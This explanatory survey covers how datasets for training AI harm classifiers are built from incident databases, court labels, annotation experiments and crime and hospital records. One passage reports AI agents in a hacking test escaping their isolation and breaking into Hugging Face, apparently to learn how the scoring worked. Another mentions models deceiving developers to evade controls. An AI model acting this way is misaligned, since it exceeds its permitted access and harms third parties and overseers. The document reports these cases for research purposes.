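Agreement can look high simply because one answer is much more common than the others. In *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the reference label for patient harm in 75.0% of cases, but its kappa was only 0.175. Kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that chance would produce:

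κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

With *p*ₒ = 0.75 and κ = 0.175, *p*ₑ is about 0.70. A coder who ignored the complaints and gave the same mix of answers at random would have matched the reference about 70% of the time, so reading them raised agreement by only five percentage points. Results for severity were also poor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

Models have an easier task when the label is a plain fact. In *Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Models to Classify Phase of Flight* (2025), two neural networks learned from 27,000 NTSB reports to identify the phase of flight in which an event occurred. Both were right more than 68% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven phases. Causes are harder to fit into a short list. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues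 (2026) had four language models write the root causes of 19 radiotherapy incidents, and evaluated the results partly through expert judgement. Nineteen cases can show that the idea is workable, but they are too few to estimate how often a model gets the cause wrong.

### Collections of AI incidents

Aviation databases inspired the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that volunteers help to fill. But the AIID has no investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that the AIID relies mainly on news articles, which seldom contain enough technical detail to show why a system failed. The AIID's editors have tried to get developers and users of the systems to respond, but only 5.8% of new incidents have a response.

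The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) are also widely used. The counts below for the AIID and the OECD monitor come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The older count for AIAAIC comes from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025).

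| Collection | What counts as an incident | How articles become incidents | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm, or near harm, that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment | Contributors submit articles, and human editors link them to incidents | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) |
| OECD monitor | An event, or series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to one of a list of harms | Software supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) |
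| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public and causes a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Anyone can submit an event, and people review it | 905 incidents (May 2024) |

The AIID's definition requires only an *alleged* harm, and its guidance accepts a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. The OECD monitor separates incidents from hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident but have not. AIAAIC's definition requires an incident to be public, so it excludes harms that companies keep quiet. AIAAIC also shares its data on harms only with premium members, which makes the labels harder to obtain.

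The news does not cover all harms equally. Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions that a case must meet before it appears in a database. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it with AI, record it and disclose it, and the report then has to reach the database and be judged to fit its definition of an incident. If each condition excluded half of the remaining cases, fewer than 2% would meet all six. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user is more likely to appear in a database than a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

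Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents by May 2024, and that its articles came mostly from American and British outlets. Nearly half of AIAAIC's incidents concerned the United States.

### One event, several articles

In March 2026 the AIID held 5,499 articles and other reports on 1,366 incidents, according to figures cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). That is about four reports per incident, and editors have to decide which reports describe the same incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reprints an example in which a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. According to the AIID's summary, 24 workers were hospitalised, but one linked article reports one worker in critical condition and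 another 54 who needed treatment. A program that extracted the number of victims could return 24, 54 or 55.

Russo and colleagues tried to automate the linking of new articles to known incidents. Their program turns each text into a list of numbers, measures how similar the lists are, and shows the editor the incidents that match most closely. It ranked the right incident considerably higher when it used the full description as well as the title.

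The OECD monitor already links articles about the same event automatically, but only within four-day windows. Newspapers often return to an event months later, when a lawsuit begins or a journalist writes about a trend, and the monitor may then list the event again as a new incident.

Mengesha and colleagues saw the effect when they searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained. Of the AIID's 12 entries for the same year, six concerned individuals, three described safety tests and three were composite stories about many users. A language model estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all of them from two of the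 composite stories.

For training, duplicates are worse than a wrong total. If one death appears in 20 entries, it gets 20 times the weight in training of a death that appears once, and a random split will put some of the copies in the test set. Composite stories contain no single actor, act or victim to label. A builder would need to remove the duplicates and composites by hand, or at least check a program's attempt to remove them, so the OECD monitor's larger size is much less of an advantage than it seems.

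### Coding harm and intent

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed a stricter scheme, which AIID editors can add to an entry. Under its AI Harm Taxonomy, an event counts as AI harm only if it has four elements, as Krawczyk and colleagues explain:

- an entity that suffered the harm
- a harmful event or issue
- an AI system that was involved
- a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour

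These work like the elements of an offence, because the label does not apply if one is missing. In the warehouse case, the workers suffered the harm, the event was the release of the spray, and the link was that the robot punctured the can. If a worker had dropped the can while a robot stood nearby, there would be no link and so no AI harm. It is less certain that an AI system was involved, because one of the articles mentions only an "automated machine".

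None of the four elements is a mental state, though most crimes require one. CSET's scheme has a separate field for intent, which records whether the AI system was designed to do harm and, if so, whether the harm that occurred was the intended one. It does not record the user's intent. If a fraudster cloned a voice with ordinary speech software to cheat a victim, the field would record no intended harm, because the software was not designed to do harm. Annotators can leave such fields empty, and Krawczyk and colleagues report that most entries have only the basic data.

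In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) also examined the role people played. Two of them hand-coded 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC for whether the main source of the harm was human or technical, and whether the harm was intentional. Malicious use was a common cause. The two coders discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, so a builder gets one clean label per incident but can't see which cases were hard.

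Where an article did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, the coders assumed the worst case, so some of their outcome labels describe harm that may never have happened. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down. The coders assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered badly, although the dog may have been beyond help. This rule is reasonable for a survey of risks, but a harm model trained on the labels would learn to treat uncertain outcomes as severe.

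Intent is harder to label when the AI system is the actor. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). As far as METR could tell, their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

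Labelling the break-in either "intentional" or "unintentional" would mislead the model. "Unintentional" would group it with software crashes, although hundreds of agents worked towards a goal, and "intentional" would group it with ordinary burglary, although harm to Hugging Face was apparently not the goal and presumably no human wanted it. A builder could instead record separately whether any person wanted the outcome, whether the system's actions served a goal, what that goal seemed to be, and what evidence there is for it. Evidence is likely to be the limiting factor, because a newspaper article would rarely include the agents' reasoning, which METR's inquiry covered.

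### Turning failures into paired conversations

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, collected what chatbots wrote instead of summaries of what went wrong. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AIID, social media and news sites, and kept 68 conversations whose exact words were public in full or in large part. In one, a user asked Meta's BlenderBot who was a terrorist, and it named a Dutch former member of the European Parliament.

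GPT-4o drafted a corrected version of each conversation, changing only the chatbot's lines, and the researchers edited the draft. In the corrected BlenderBot conversation, the chatbot explains what the word "terrorist" means. Because both versions contain the same user questions, a model can't tell them apart by topic and has to rely on the chatbot's answers. This design is better than pairing reports of violations with company privacy policies, as one of the datasets for European data protection law did.

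Le Jeune and colleagues, however, used "harm" in an unusual sense. They included failures that could hurt the organisation running the chatbot, and damage to its reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of cases. The dataset could not include harm to a user if that harm never became public. More than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information.

The researchers ran ten safety filters on the conversations, and three general language models prompted with a description of the dataset's own hazard categories. The table gives a selection of the results. A good filter would have 68 in the first column of figures and 0 in the second.

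| System | Unsafe versions flagged | Corrected versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a prompt | 60 | 3 |

The paper's false alarm percentages are misleading because they show what share of a system's flags fell on corrected conversations, instead of what share of the 68 corrected conversations the system flagged. The paper gives 40% for LLM Guard, which flagged 51% of the corrected conversations, and 29% for Llama Guard, which flagged 18%. Lakera flagged nearly as many corrected conversations as unsafe ones, so it hardly distinguished between them on this data.

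The comparison gave the general models an advantage because they received the hazard categories, whereas OpenAI's filter looks for things such as violence and hate and cannot detect that a chatbot has invented a discount. GPT-4o had also drafted the corrected versions and may have classified them as safe because they were in its own style, though Claude did about as well without that advantage. For filters that cannot read a whole conversation, the researchers counted an unsafe conversation as detected even if the filter had flagged only the user's words, so some detections may have nothing to do with the chatbot's mistake. All the systems date from early 2025 or before, and Le Jeune and colleagues advise against using a set of 68 conversations as a quantitative benchmark.

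### How reliable the labels are

Lambros and Wilson (2026) tested labels on a much larger scale in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. OWASP is a volunteer organisation for software security that publishes a ranking of the main risks in applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson help to lead the ranking project, but their analysis is not an official OWASP document. They gathered 6,639 incidents, 6,297 from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC. They then used votes from three language models to decide which of 20 categories, if any, each incident belonged to.

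Human checks showed that the accuracy of the labels varied widely by category. The models were right 93% of the time when they chose "prompt injection" (smuggling instructions into the text that a system reads), but only 13% of the time when they chose "vector and embedding weaknesses" (attacks on the numerical form in which a system stores text). These checks covered only the vulnerability databases. Nobody measured the accuracy of the models' labels for the AIAAIC incidents, although these are closest to what most people mean by harm.

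Part of the trouble is that the categories overlap. A fake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, as the use of AI as a weapon, or as an attack that uses video to get around safety measures. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that human reviewers also found such cases hard to classify. The choice matters because misinformation ranked second by number of incidents but only thirteenth in a survey of experts.

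Lambros and Wilson also classified a second corpus of 46 incidents involving AI agents, compiled independently by another OWASP group. Their classification reproduced 26% of the label assignments. If each incident had one label, that is 12 out of 46, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 16% and 40%. Random choice among 20 categories would give about 5%, so the labels are not arbitrary. They call the result modest corroboration, which seems generous when about three-quarters of the assignments did not match. However, the new incidents differed in kind from the old ones, so the categories may simply fit agents badly.

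The paper also appears to contradict itself about harms that fit none of the categories. It says in one place that the models labelled 2,394 incidents out of scope, and in another that the 2026 classifier never uses the out-of-scope label. A builder reusing the labels would have to settle this first, because it affects more than a third of the data.

### Mandatory reports

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could reduce dependence on the press. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues object that this definition leaves out many harms most people would call serious.

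The Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to report them to national authorities. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment may not mention incident reports by name, but providers will probably have little to report under Article 73 until the rules on high-risk systems apply.

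California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires only the developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". These include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Deception by a model can also count if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. To apply that rule, a developer would have to decide what the model's behaviour was for, much as an annotator of the Hugging Face case would. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

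Few of these reports are likely to become training data. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU has no duty to combine or publish the reports, and that neither state law requires public disclosure. California exempts the reports from its public records law and, starting in 2027, will publish only anonymous, aggregated summaries. These summaries can show how many incidents occurred, but they cannot provide descriptions of individual incidents to pair with labels. Reports of self-driving car crashes are the main exception. Since 2021 the American road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. It publishes the reports with the severity of the injuries and, unless the company claims confidentiality, a narrative of the crash.

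## Experiments on how people label facts and violations

A builder who has extracted features from judgments or incident reports can compute further labels from those features. If a school forbids fried food, for example, people could mark which photos of meals show fried food, and a program could count each of those meals as a violation. Alternatively, the builder could show people the rule and ask whether each meal breaks it. Answers to the factual question "Does this meal contain fried food?" are descriptive labels, and answers to "Does this meal break the rule?" are normative labels. In experiments, the two methods give different results, even though the rule depends only on whether a meal contains fried food.

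### Four invented rules

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence. The researchers wrote four rules, each listing three features, and an item broke a rule if it had any of that rule's features. The last column of the table shows how much higher the violation rate was with descriptive labels, on average, in percentage points.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Gap |
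|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 |
| Dogs in a block of flats | Large; badly groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 |

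Each setting had 2,000 photos or comments. The team recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. One group answered yes or no for each feature without seeing the rule, and a single "yes" counted as a violation. Another group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it and then ticked the features that justified the decision. Twenty people from each group labelled each item, and nobody could join more than one group in the same setting.

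For the school meals, 241 people gave descriptive labels and 262 gave normative ones. A gap of 15 to 20 points is equivalent to three or four people in 20. Suppose that 12 of 20 descriptive answers imply that a plate of chicken and chips is a violation. With an average gap, only eight or nine of 20 people in the normative group would call it one, so a majority vote would ban the meal based on descriptive labels but allow it based on normative ones.

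The groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the individual meals, or about 756 photos. This is a large share, because with 20 answers per group, a difference near the middle of the scale is significant only if it reaches about six or seven people. The share was 63% among contentious meals, where at least a fifth of the descriptive answers disagreed with the rest.

The effect was much weaker for forum comments, which are the closest of the four to what a text filter would judge. Only 3.5% of them showed a significant difference, which chance alone could produce at the usual 5% threshold. But the gap across all 2,000 comments was too consistent to be chance. The researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so ordinary data, with fewer borderline cases, would probably show smaller gaps.

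### Models trained on each kind of label

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on either the descriptive or the normative labels, and tested them all on normative labels for new items. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate in all four settings and more often predicted a violation where people saw none. Switching from normative to descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

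For the comments, switching to a larger text model raised accuracy by 2.12%, while training the smaller model on normative labels raised it by 5.54%. These results varied a lot between training runs, so the exact gains are uncertain.

The test assumes that the normative group was right, which is reasonable if a developer wants to reproduce human decisions about a rule. A developer who wants to know whether a meal contains fried food should use the descriptive labels, because the normative group is too reluctant to say so for that purpose.

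### Possible reasons for the gap

People who know the rule also know the setting, which could affect their answers, since a skirt may seem short for an office but not for a party. To test this, the team gave another group the context without the rule, asking for example about clothes that "could be worn in an office or school setting". This group's answers still differed from the normative ones. For meals and dogs, adding the context made no significant difference to the descriptive answers, so context can't explain the two largest gaps.

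The wording and order of the questions don't seem to explain the gap either. On a subset of the data, asking whether an item complied with the rule gave much the same results as asking whether it violated the rule. It also didn't matter whether people judged the violation before or after the features. Order has mattered in other experiments. In a study by Simon and Mahan, jurors convicted less often if they had first estimated how likely the defendant was to have committed the act.

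Part of the gap may arise because one wrong "yes" on any of the three features is enough to produce a violation. Suppose an item has none of the features, but a hurried annotator wrongly answers "yes" to each one 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the program will report a violation in 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of cases, compared with 10% for someone who makes one overall judgement with the same error rate. These accumulated errors cannot explain the whole gap, because the descriptive group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than the normative group did.

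The remaining explanation is leniency. People may give borderline cases the benefit of the doubt when judging violations, because a wrong finding could harm a person, whereas a wrong factual answer only misdescribes a photo. Balagopalan and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits the direction of the gap. But they did not vary the consequences of a violation, and Balagopalan acknowledged to Zewe, in the MIT News article *Study*, that they "didn't explicitly test why this happens". An experiment could test this explanation by telling some annotators that a violation leads to a reminder and others that it leads to expulsion.

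Differences between the groups are harder to rule out because the researchers released each group's tasks in successive batches and let workers pick them up, instead of assigning people at random. The normative task also took longer and paid slightly more, which may have attracted more careful workers or encouraged more careful work. The gap persisted when the researchers adjusted for age and gender, but they had these details for only some participants.

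### What this could mean for legal sources

A verdict is a normative label given by someone who knows what a conviction does to the defendant. The features that an annotator extracts from an incident report, or checks against the wording of a statute, are closer to descriptive labels. A harm model that extracts such features and combines them mechanically may therefore judge more harshly than a court. The experiment didn't involve courts or crimes, so this is an inference.

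There are good reasons to doubt that the effect carries over in full. Any one feature was enough to violate an invented rule, whereas a crime requires all its elements. A program that detects each of three elements 90% of the time when it is present will find all three in only 0.9³ = 73% of true cases. Missed elements make mechanical combination more lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues also left out features that depend on intent or specialist knowledge, and their participants had no legal training. According to Zewe, the team wants to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers.

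Excessive harshness is probably a greater risk when the features come from incident reports than when they come from judgments, because a court's description of the facts already reflects its verdict.

### Splitting hate speech law into smaller questions

Hate speech law is a more realistic test, because annotators have to apply a real legal definition to short texts. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, worked with an EU decision from 2008 that obliges member states to punish public incitement to hatred or violence against certain groups. They divided it into two main questions:

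- Does the post refer to a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, or to a person as a member of one?
- Does the post incite hatred or violence against them?

Under this scheme, a post is punishable only if both answers are yes. "Still too few synagogues on fire" meets both conditions. A call to shoot left-wingers incites violence, but the EU decision does not protect political groups, so the post is not punishable.

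In a trial run, the team compared three ways of labelling 156 posts, which were invented because German prosecutors would have had to investigate real ones. Prosecutors who relied on their training agreed closely with each other. Laypeople who read the German statute and judged the posts directly agreed very little. Laypeople who answered the smaller questions were more consistent and closer to the prosecutors. Splitting the rule into smaller questions therefore made untrained annotators' labels more reliable, which is a strong argument for descriptive labels even if they turn out somewhat too harsh.

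Two laypeople then labelled all 1,000 German posts, and a lawyer labelled 101 of them. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.52 to 0.70 on whether a post referred to a protected group and 0.52 to 0.69 on whether it incited anything. It was only 0.33 to 0.43 on whether the post was punishable.

Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. That does not quite fit their method, which derives the "punishable" label automatically from the other answers. More likely, disagreements about the group and the conduct added up to disagreement on the label, and kappa also tends to be low for rare labels. The smaller questions were not all factual, since the one about inciting hatred required a difficult judgement, with kappa ranging from 0.00 to 0.39.

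The legal standard excluded most offensive posts. Of 425 tweets that an earlier project had classified as abusive or insulting, 0.9% were punishable. Even among posts that volunteers had written as examples of incitement, only 13.5% were punishable, partly because the volunteers also attacked groups that the EU decision does not cover, such as women and refugees.

The models they trained are now outdated. One that predicted "punishable" directly found 28% of the punishable posts, and 69% of the posts it flagged were punishable. Another method used separate models for the smaller questions and combined their answers with the rule. It found 43% of the punishable posts, and 41% of its flags were correct. The data contained 40 punishable posts. The direct model flagged about 16 posts and the combined method about 42. The combined method was harsher, as expected from the inference about legal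 features, but its total was also closer to the true number.

### Annotators with legal training

In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) had ten law students label violations directly. At least three students judged each post against eleven definitions: two sections of the Canadian Criminal Code, four provincial or territorial human rights codes and the policies of five social media companies. They could also answer "unclear". Agreement was fairly good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.623 (a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two annotators).

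The majority found a violation in 22 of 488 posts, or 4.5%. Thirty of the posts came from two existing datasets on implicit or context-dependent hate, where 16 of them were labelled hateful. The law students found no violation in any of the 30. The writer of one post asked how anyone could lend money to "someone who can be deported at will", which Luo and colleagues regard as discrimination but not hate speech in the legal sense.

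Annotators with legal training can still disagree when they have to apply a whole law at once. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), three people with backgrounds in criminal law, criminology and European law judged 100 hateful tweets under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. Average pairwise kappa was 0.19 for the Greek law and a little over 0.4 for the other two. The three unanimously judged only four to nine tweets prosecutable under each country's law.

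One tweet read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two annotators saw no clear racial motive, while the third judged the tweet prosecutable because of the political climate and the reference to the wall on the Mexican border. The disagreement is about whether annotators may use background knowledge, which a builder could settle in the instructions.

### Language models as annotators

Legal annotators are expensive, and the three experts needed about ten hours each to label 100 tweets, so Korre and colleagues tried using a language model, Qwen2-7B, instead. It labelled 1,000 further posts, and the team removed those where its labels conflicted with the existing hate speech labels. The model labelled 24% to 27% of the remaining posts as prosecutable, depending on the country, although the experts had agreed unanimously on few of their tweets.

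Four smaller models had average errors of 0.79 to 2.13 on a four-point scale when trained on Qwen2's labels, compared with 0.44 to 0.61 when trained on the experts' labels. Always answering "not prosecutable" would have given an error of about 0.7 to 0.8, so training on Qwen2's labels was generally worse than giving that same answer every time.

Newer and larger models have the same tendency when they judge the violation directly. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) tested six models on Zufall's posts under section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which covers incitement to hatred. It compared three methods. In the first, the prompt only asked whether a post was punishable. In the second, the prompt included the statute, definitions of each element and instructions to work through them. In the third, called Rulemapping, the model answered a separate question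 about each element and a program combined the answers.

The section requires an attack on a protected group or its members that could disturb the public peace. Von Cossel discusses a post that calls for ethnic Germans to be "wiped out". The post meets the conditions for the attack and the group, but he argues that it could not disturb the public peace because a majority does not face a realistic threat of exclusion. The program labels the post not punishable if the answer for any condition is "no".

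The table gives each method's precision and recall, in that order and separated by a slash, on 868 posts where both lay annotators had agreed. Precision is the percentage of flagged posts that were punishable according to the reference labels, and recall is the percentage of punishable posts that the model flagged.

| Model | Simple question | Full legal instructions | Elements combined by a program |
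|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35 / 89 | 49 / 69 | 86 / 89 |
| GPT-4o | 37 / 91 | 34 / 99 | 83 / 84 |
| GPT-o1 | 34 / 100 | 36 / 100 | 80 / 82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28 / 100 | 37 / 93 | 48 / 91 |
| OSS 120B | 34 / 95 | 37 / 94 | 75 / 50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33 / 97 | 29 / 100 | 73 / 14 |

The scores imply that about 80 of the 868 posts were punishable. GPT-4o flagged roughly 200 when asked the simple question and 80 when the program combined its answers. Adding the legal text to the prompt hardly helped. Von Cossel attributes the excess flags to models confusing offensive speech with illegal speech. Most models flagged Holocaust denial, for example, which is an offence under a different subsection.

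Balagopalan and colleagues found the reverse in people, who were harsher when they answered only the factual questions. The structure of the rules probably explains part of the difference, since a post has to meet every condition of section 130(1) and an error on any one of them can clear it. For example, GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the punishable posts once the program combined its answers. Language models may also lack people's reluctance to accuse someone wrongly, though neither study tested that.

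The comparison favours the combined method, however, because the reference labels were also made by combining lay annotators' answers about the elements. Nobody asked a court or a prosecutor about these posts. A lawyer's labels for 102 posts gave a similar ranking of the methods for GPT-4o, with five false alarms under the combined method and 22 under the full instructions. But only nine of those posts were punishable, and the lawyer had used the same scheme. The reference also contains about twice as many punishable posts as the 40 Zufall and colleagues reported, so the two papers seem to have combined or corrected the answers differently. An independent replication would be desirable because Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group.

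Developers still ask models directly whether a rule was violated. In *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), the prompt for detecting criminal insults and defamation tells the model to apply the standard of criminal law, not subjective feeling, and to return only the label. Von Cossel's results suggest that such an instruction is not enough by itself, but the Nürnberg team also fine-tuned its model on labelled examples, which could correct the bias. Checking this requires a test set in which people with legal training have judged the violation itself. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend such normative test sets for any model that will apply a rule, whatever labels it was trained on.

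## Harmful events that never enter the records

Charlene Murphey's death in Nashville almost left no public record of harm. Her death certificate gave a natural cause, and inspectors visited the hospital only after a complaint, ten months after she died. Other harmful events go unrecorded because nobody notices the harm or the victim tells no one. Police officers or hospital staff may hear of an event and write nothing down. Later, prosecutors may decline to charge anyone, the parties may settle, or the court may give no written reasons or leave them unpublished. A dataset built from published judgments contains only the events that made it through all these stages.

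### The recording rate

The recording rate is the share of harmful events of a given kind that end up in a given set of records. It is the product of the shares that survive each stage:

*r* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

If victims report half of all burglaries and prosecutors charge someone in a tenth of those, 5% of burglaries reach the charging records. A rate of 5% for every kind of harm would shrink the dataset but leave its proportions intact. The distortion comes from differences between kinds. If kind *k* makes up a true share *t*ₖ of all harmful events, its share of the records is

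*s*ₖ = *t*ₖ*r*ₖ / (*t*₁*r*₁ + *t*₂*r*₂ + … + *t*ₘ*r*ₘ)

Suppose two harms each happen 1,000 times a year, and the records capture 50% of one and 5% of the other. The dataset then contains 500 examples of the first harm and 50 of the second, so the first makes up 91% of the records but only half of the events.

A builder who knows the fraction *r* of events that is recorded for each harm can correct for the missing ones by giving each record a weight of 1/*r*. Suppose two harms each occur 1,000 times, but the records contain 500 events of the first and 50 of the second. Each record then counts as 2 events for the first harm and 20 for the second, which brings both totals back to 1,000. In training, the builder applies this weight to the penalty as it would a severity weight, but the weight corrects for missing events and does not measure how serious the harm is.

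### Crimes that victims report

Victim surveys are the main source of recording rates for crime. The US National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of people aged 12 or older what crimes they have experienced and whether the police found out. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that the police heard of about 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes that year. Victims who had not gone to the police said, for example, that they feared reprisal, did not want to get the offender into trouble, or believed the police could not help.

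| Crime | Estimated number, 2024 | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 560,890 | 46.0% | 23.6% |
| Robbery | 642,150 | 42.4% | 73.4% |
| Aggravated assault | 1,341,950 | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Simple assault | 4,126,640 | 40.9% | 40.4% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 1,609,650 | 42.7% | 40.7% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 841,120 | 72.4% | 75.0% |
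| Other theft | 10,618,790 | 24.8% | 25.4% |

Car theft is reported to police at a high rate every year, probably because insurers want a police report. The 2024 figures for rape and robbery show a distortion much like the one in the invented example. The survey found 1.1 robberies for every rape or sexual assault, but among the crimes police heard about, the ratio was 3.6 to one (about 471,000 robberies and 132,000 rapes or sexual assaults).

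The survey leaves out homicide because it relies on interviews with victims, and it does not cover children under 12 or people living in institutions such as prisons. It therefore gives no recording rate for the abuse of small children, which is surely among the harms that a developer most wants a model to recognise.

The survey's estimates also depend on its questions. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, gave half of the sample the old questionnaire and the other half a new one with shorter, more specific questions. The Good Men Project's *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows* reports a rate of 14.4 simple assaults per 1,000 people from the old questionnaire and 18.8 from the new one. If the new questions helped people remember more assaults, every recording rate calculated from the old questionnaire was too high. The estimates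 are also uncertain because only 53% of eligible households completed the 2025 interviews, according to CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year*.

Once the police record an incident, the record usually reaches the national figures. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) describes the FBI's collection of incidents from police agencies, which includes homicides. The agencies that took part in 2025 covered about 96% of the population served by enrolled agencies, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). This figure does not measure how often an officer hears a complaint and files no report.

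Many more cases drop out at the next stage. In 2025, police agencies cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes, according to Kiowa County Press' *Violent crime in US fell at record pace in 2025*. A crime is cleared when police arrest someone or close the case for an exceptional reason, such as the suspect's death. The FBI's violent crime figures exclude simple assault, so the matching survey figure is the 60.2% of more serious violent crimes that were reported to police in 2024. Multiplying the reporting and clearance rates gives about 29% of serious violent crimes and 5% of property crimes that are both reported and cleared. This is a rough estimate, since the years differ and the FBI also counts thefts from businesses. It suggests that a dataset of cleared crimes over-represents serious violence about fivefold relative to property crime. That might suit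 a developer training a filter, but the same data would be a poor guide to which harms are common.

### Harm that hospitals do not capture

Hospitals have no victim survey, but the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) used medical records to measure how many harm events they miss. Its reviewers examined the records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and found 299 harm events. They asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or surveillance systems had captured these events. The hospitals had missed half of them, according to *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025).

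*Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025) reports that hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 harm events for which they gave answers, or 35%. They had missed 49%, and reviewers could not tell whether they had captured the remaining 16% (Fierce Healthcare, *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*). The recording rate is therefore between 35% and 51%, much higher than the 14% that the same office reported in 2012.

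According to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review, staff left out 46% of the missed events because they did not consider them harm, often regarding them as known complications or side effects. Some hospitals required a report only for serious injury or death. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. The definition of harm thus affects a dataset before any annotator sees it, and a model trained on the captured events would learn the hospitals' narrow definition.

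Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals were no more reliable at capturing the worst events than less serious ones, and were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures than other kinds of harm. Teaching hospitals missed 62% of events and other hospitals 46%, possibly because teaching hospitals provide more complex care. Model builders could therefore be wrong to assume that the best-known hospitals keep the fullest records.

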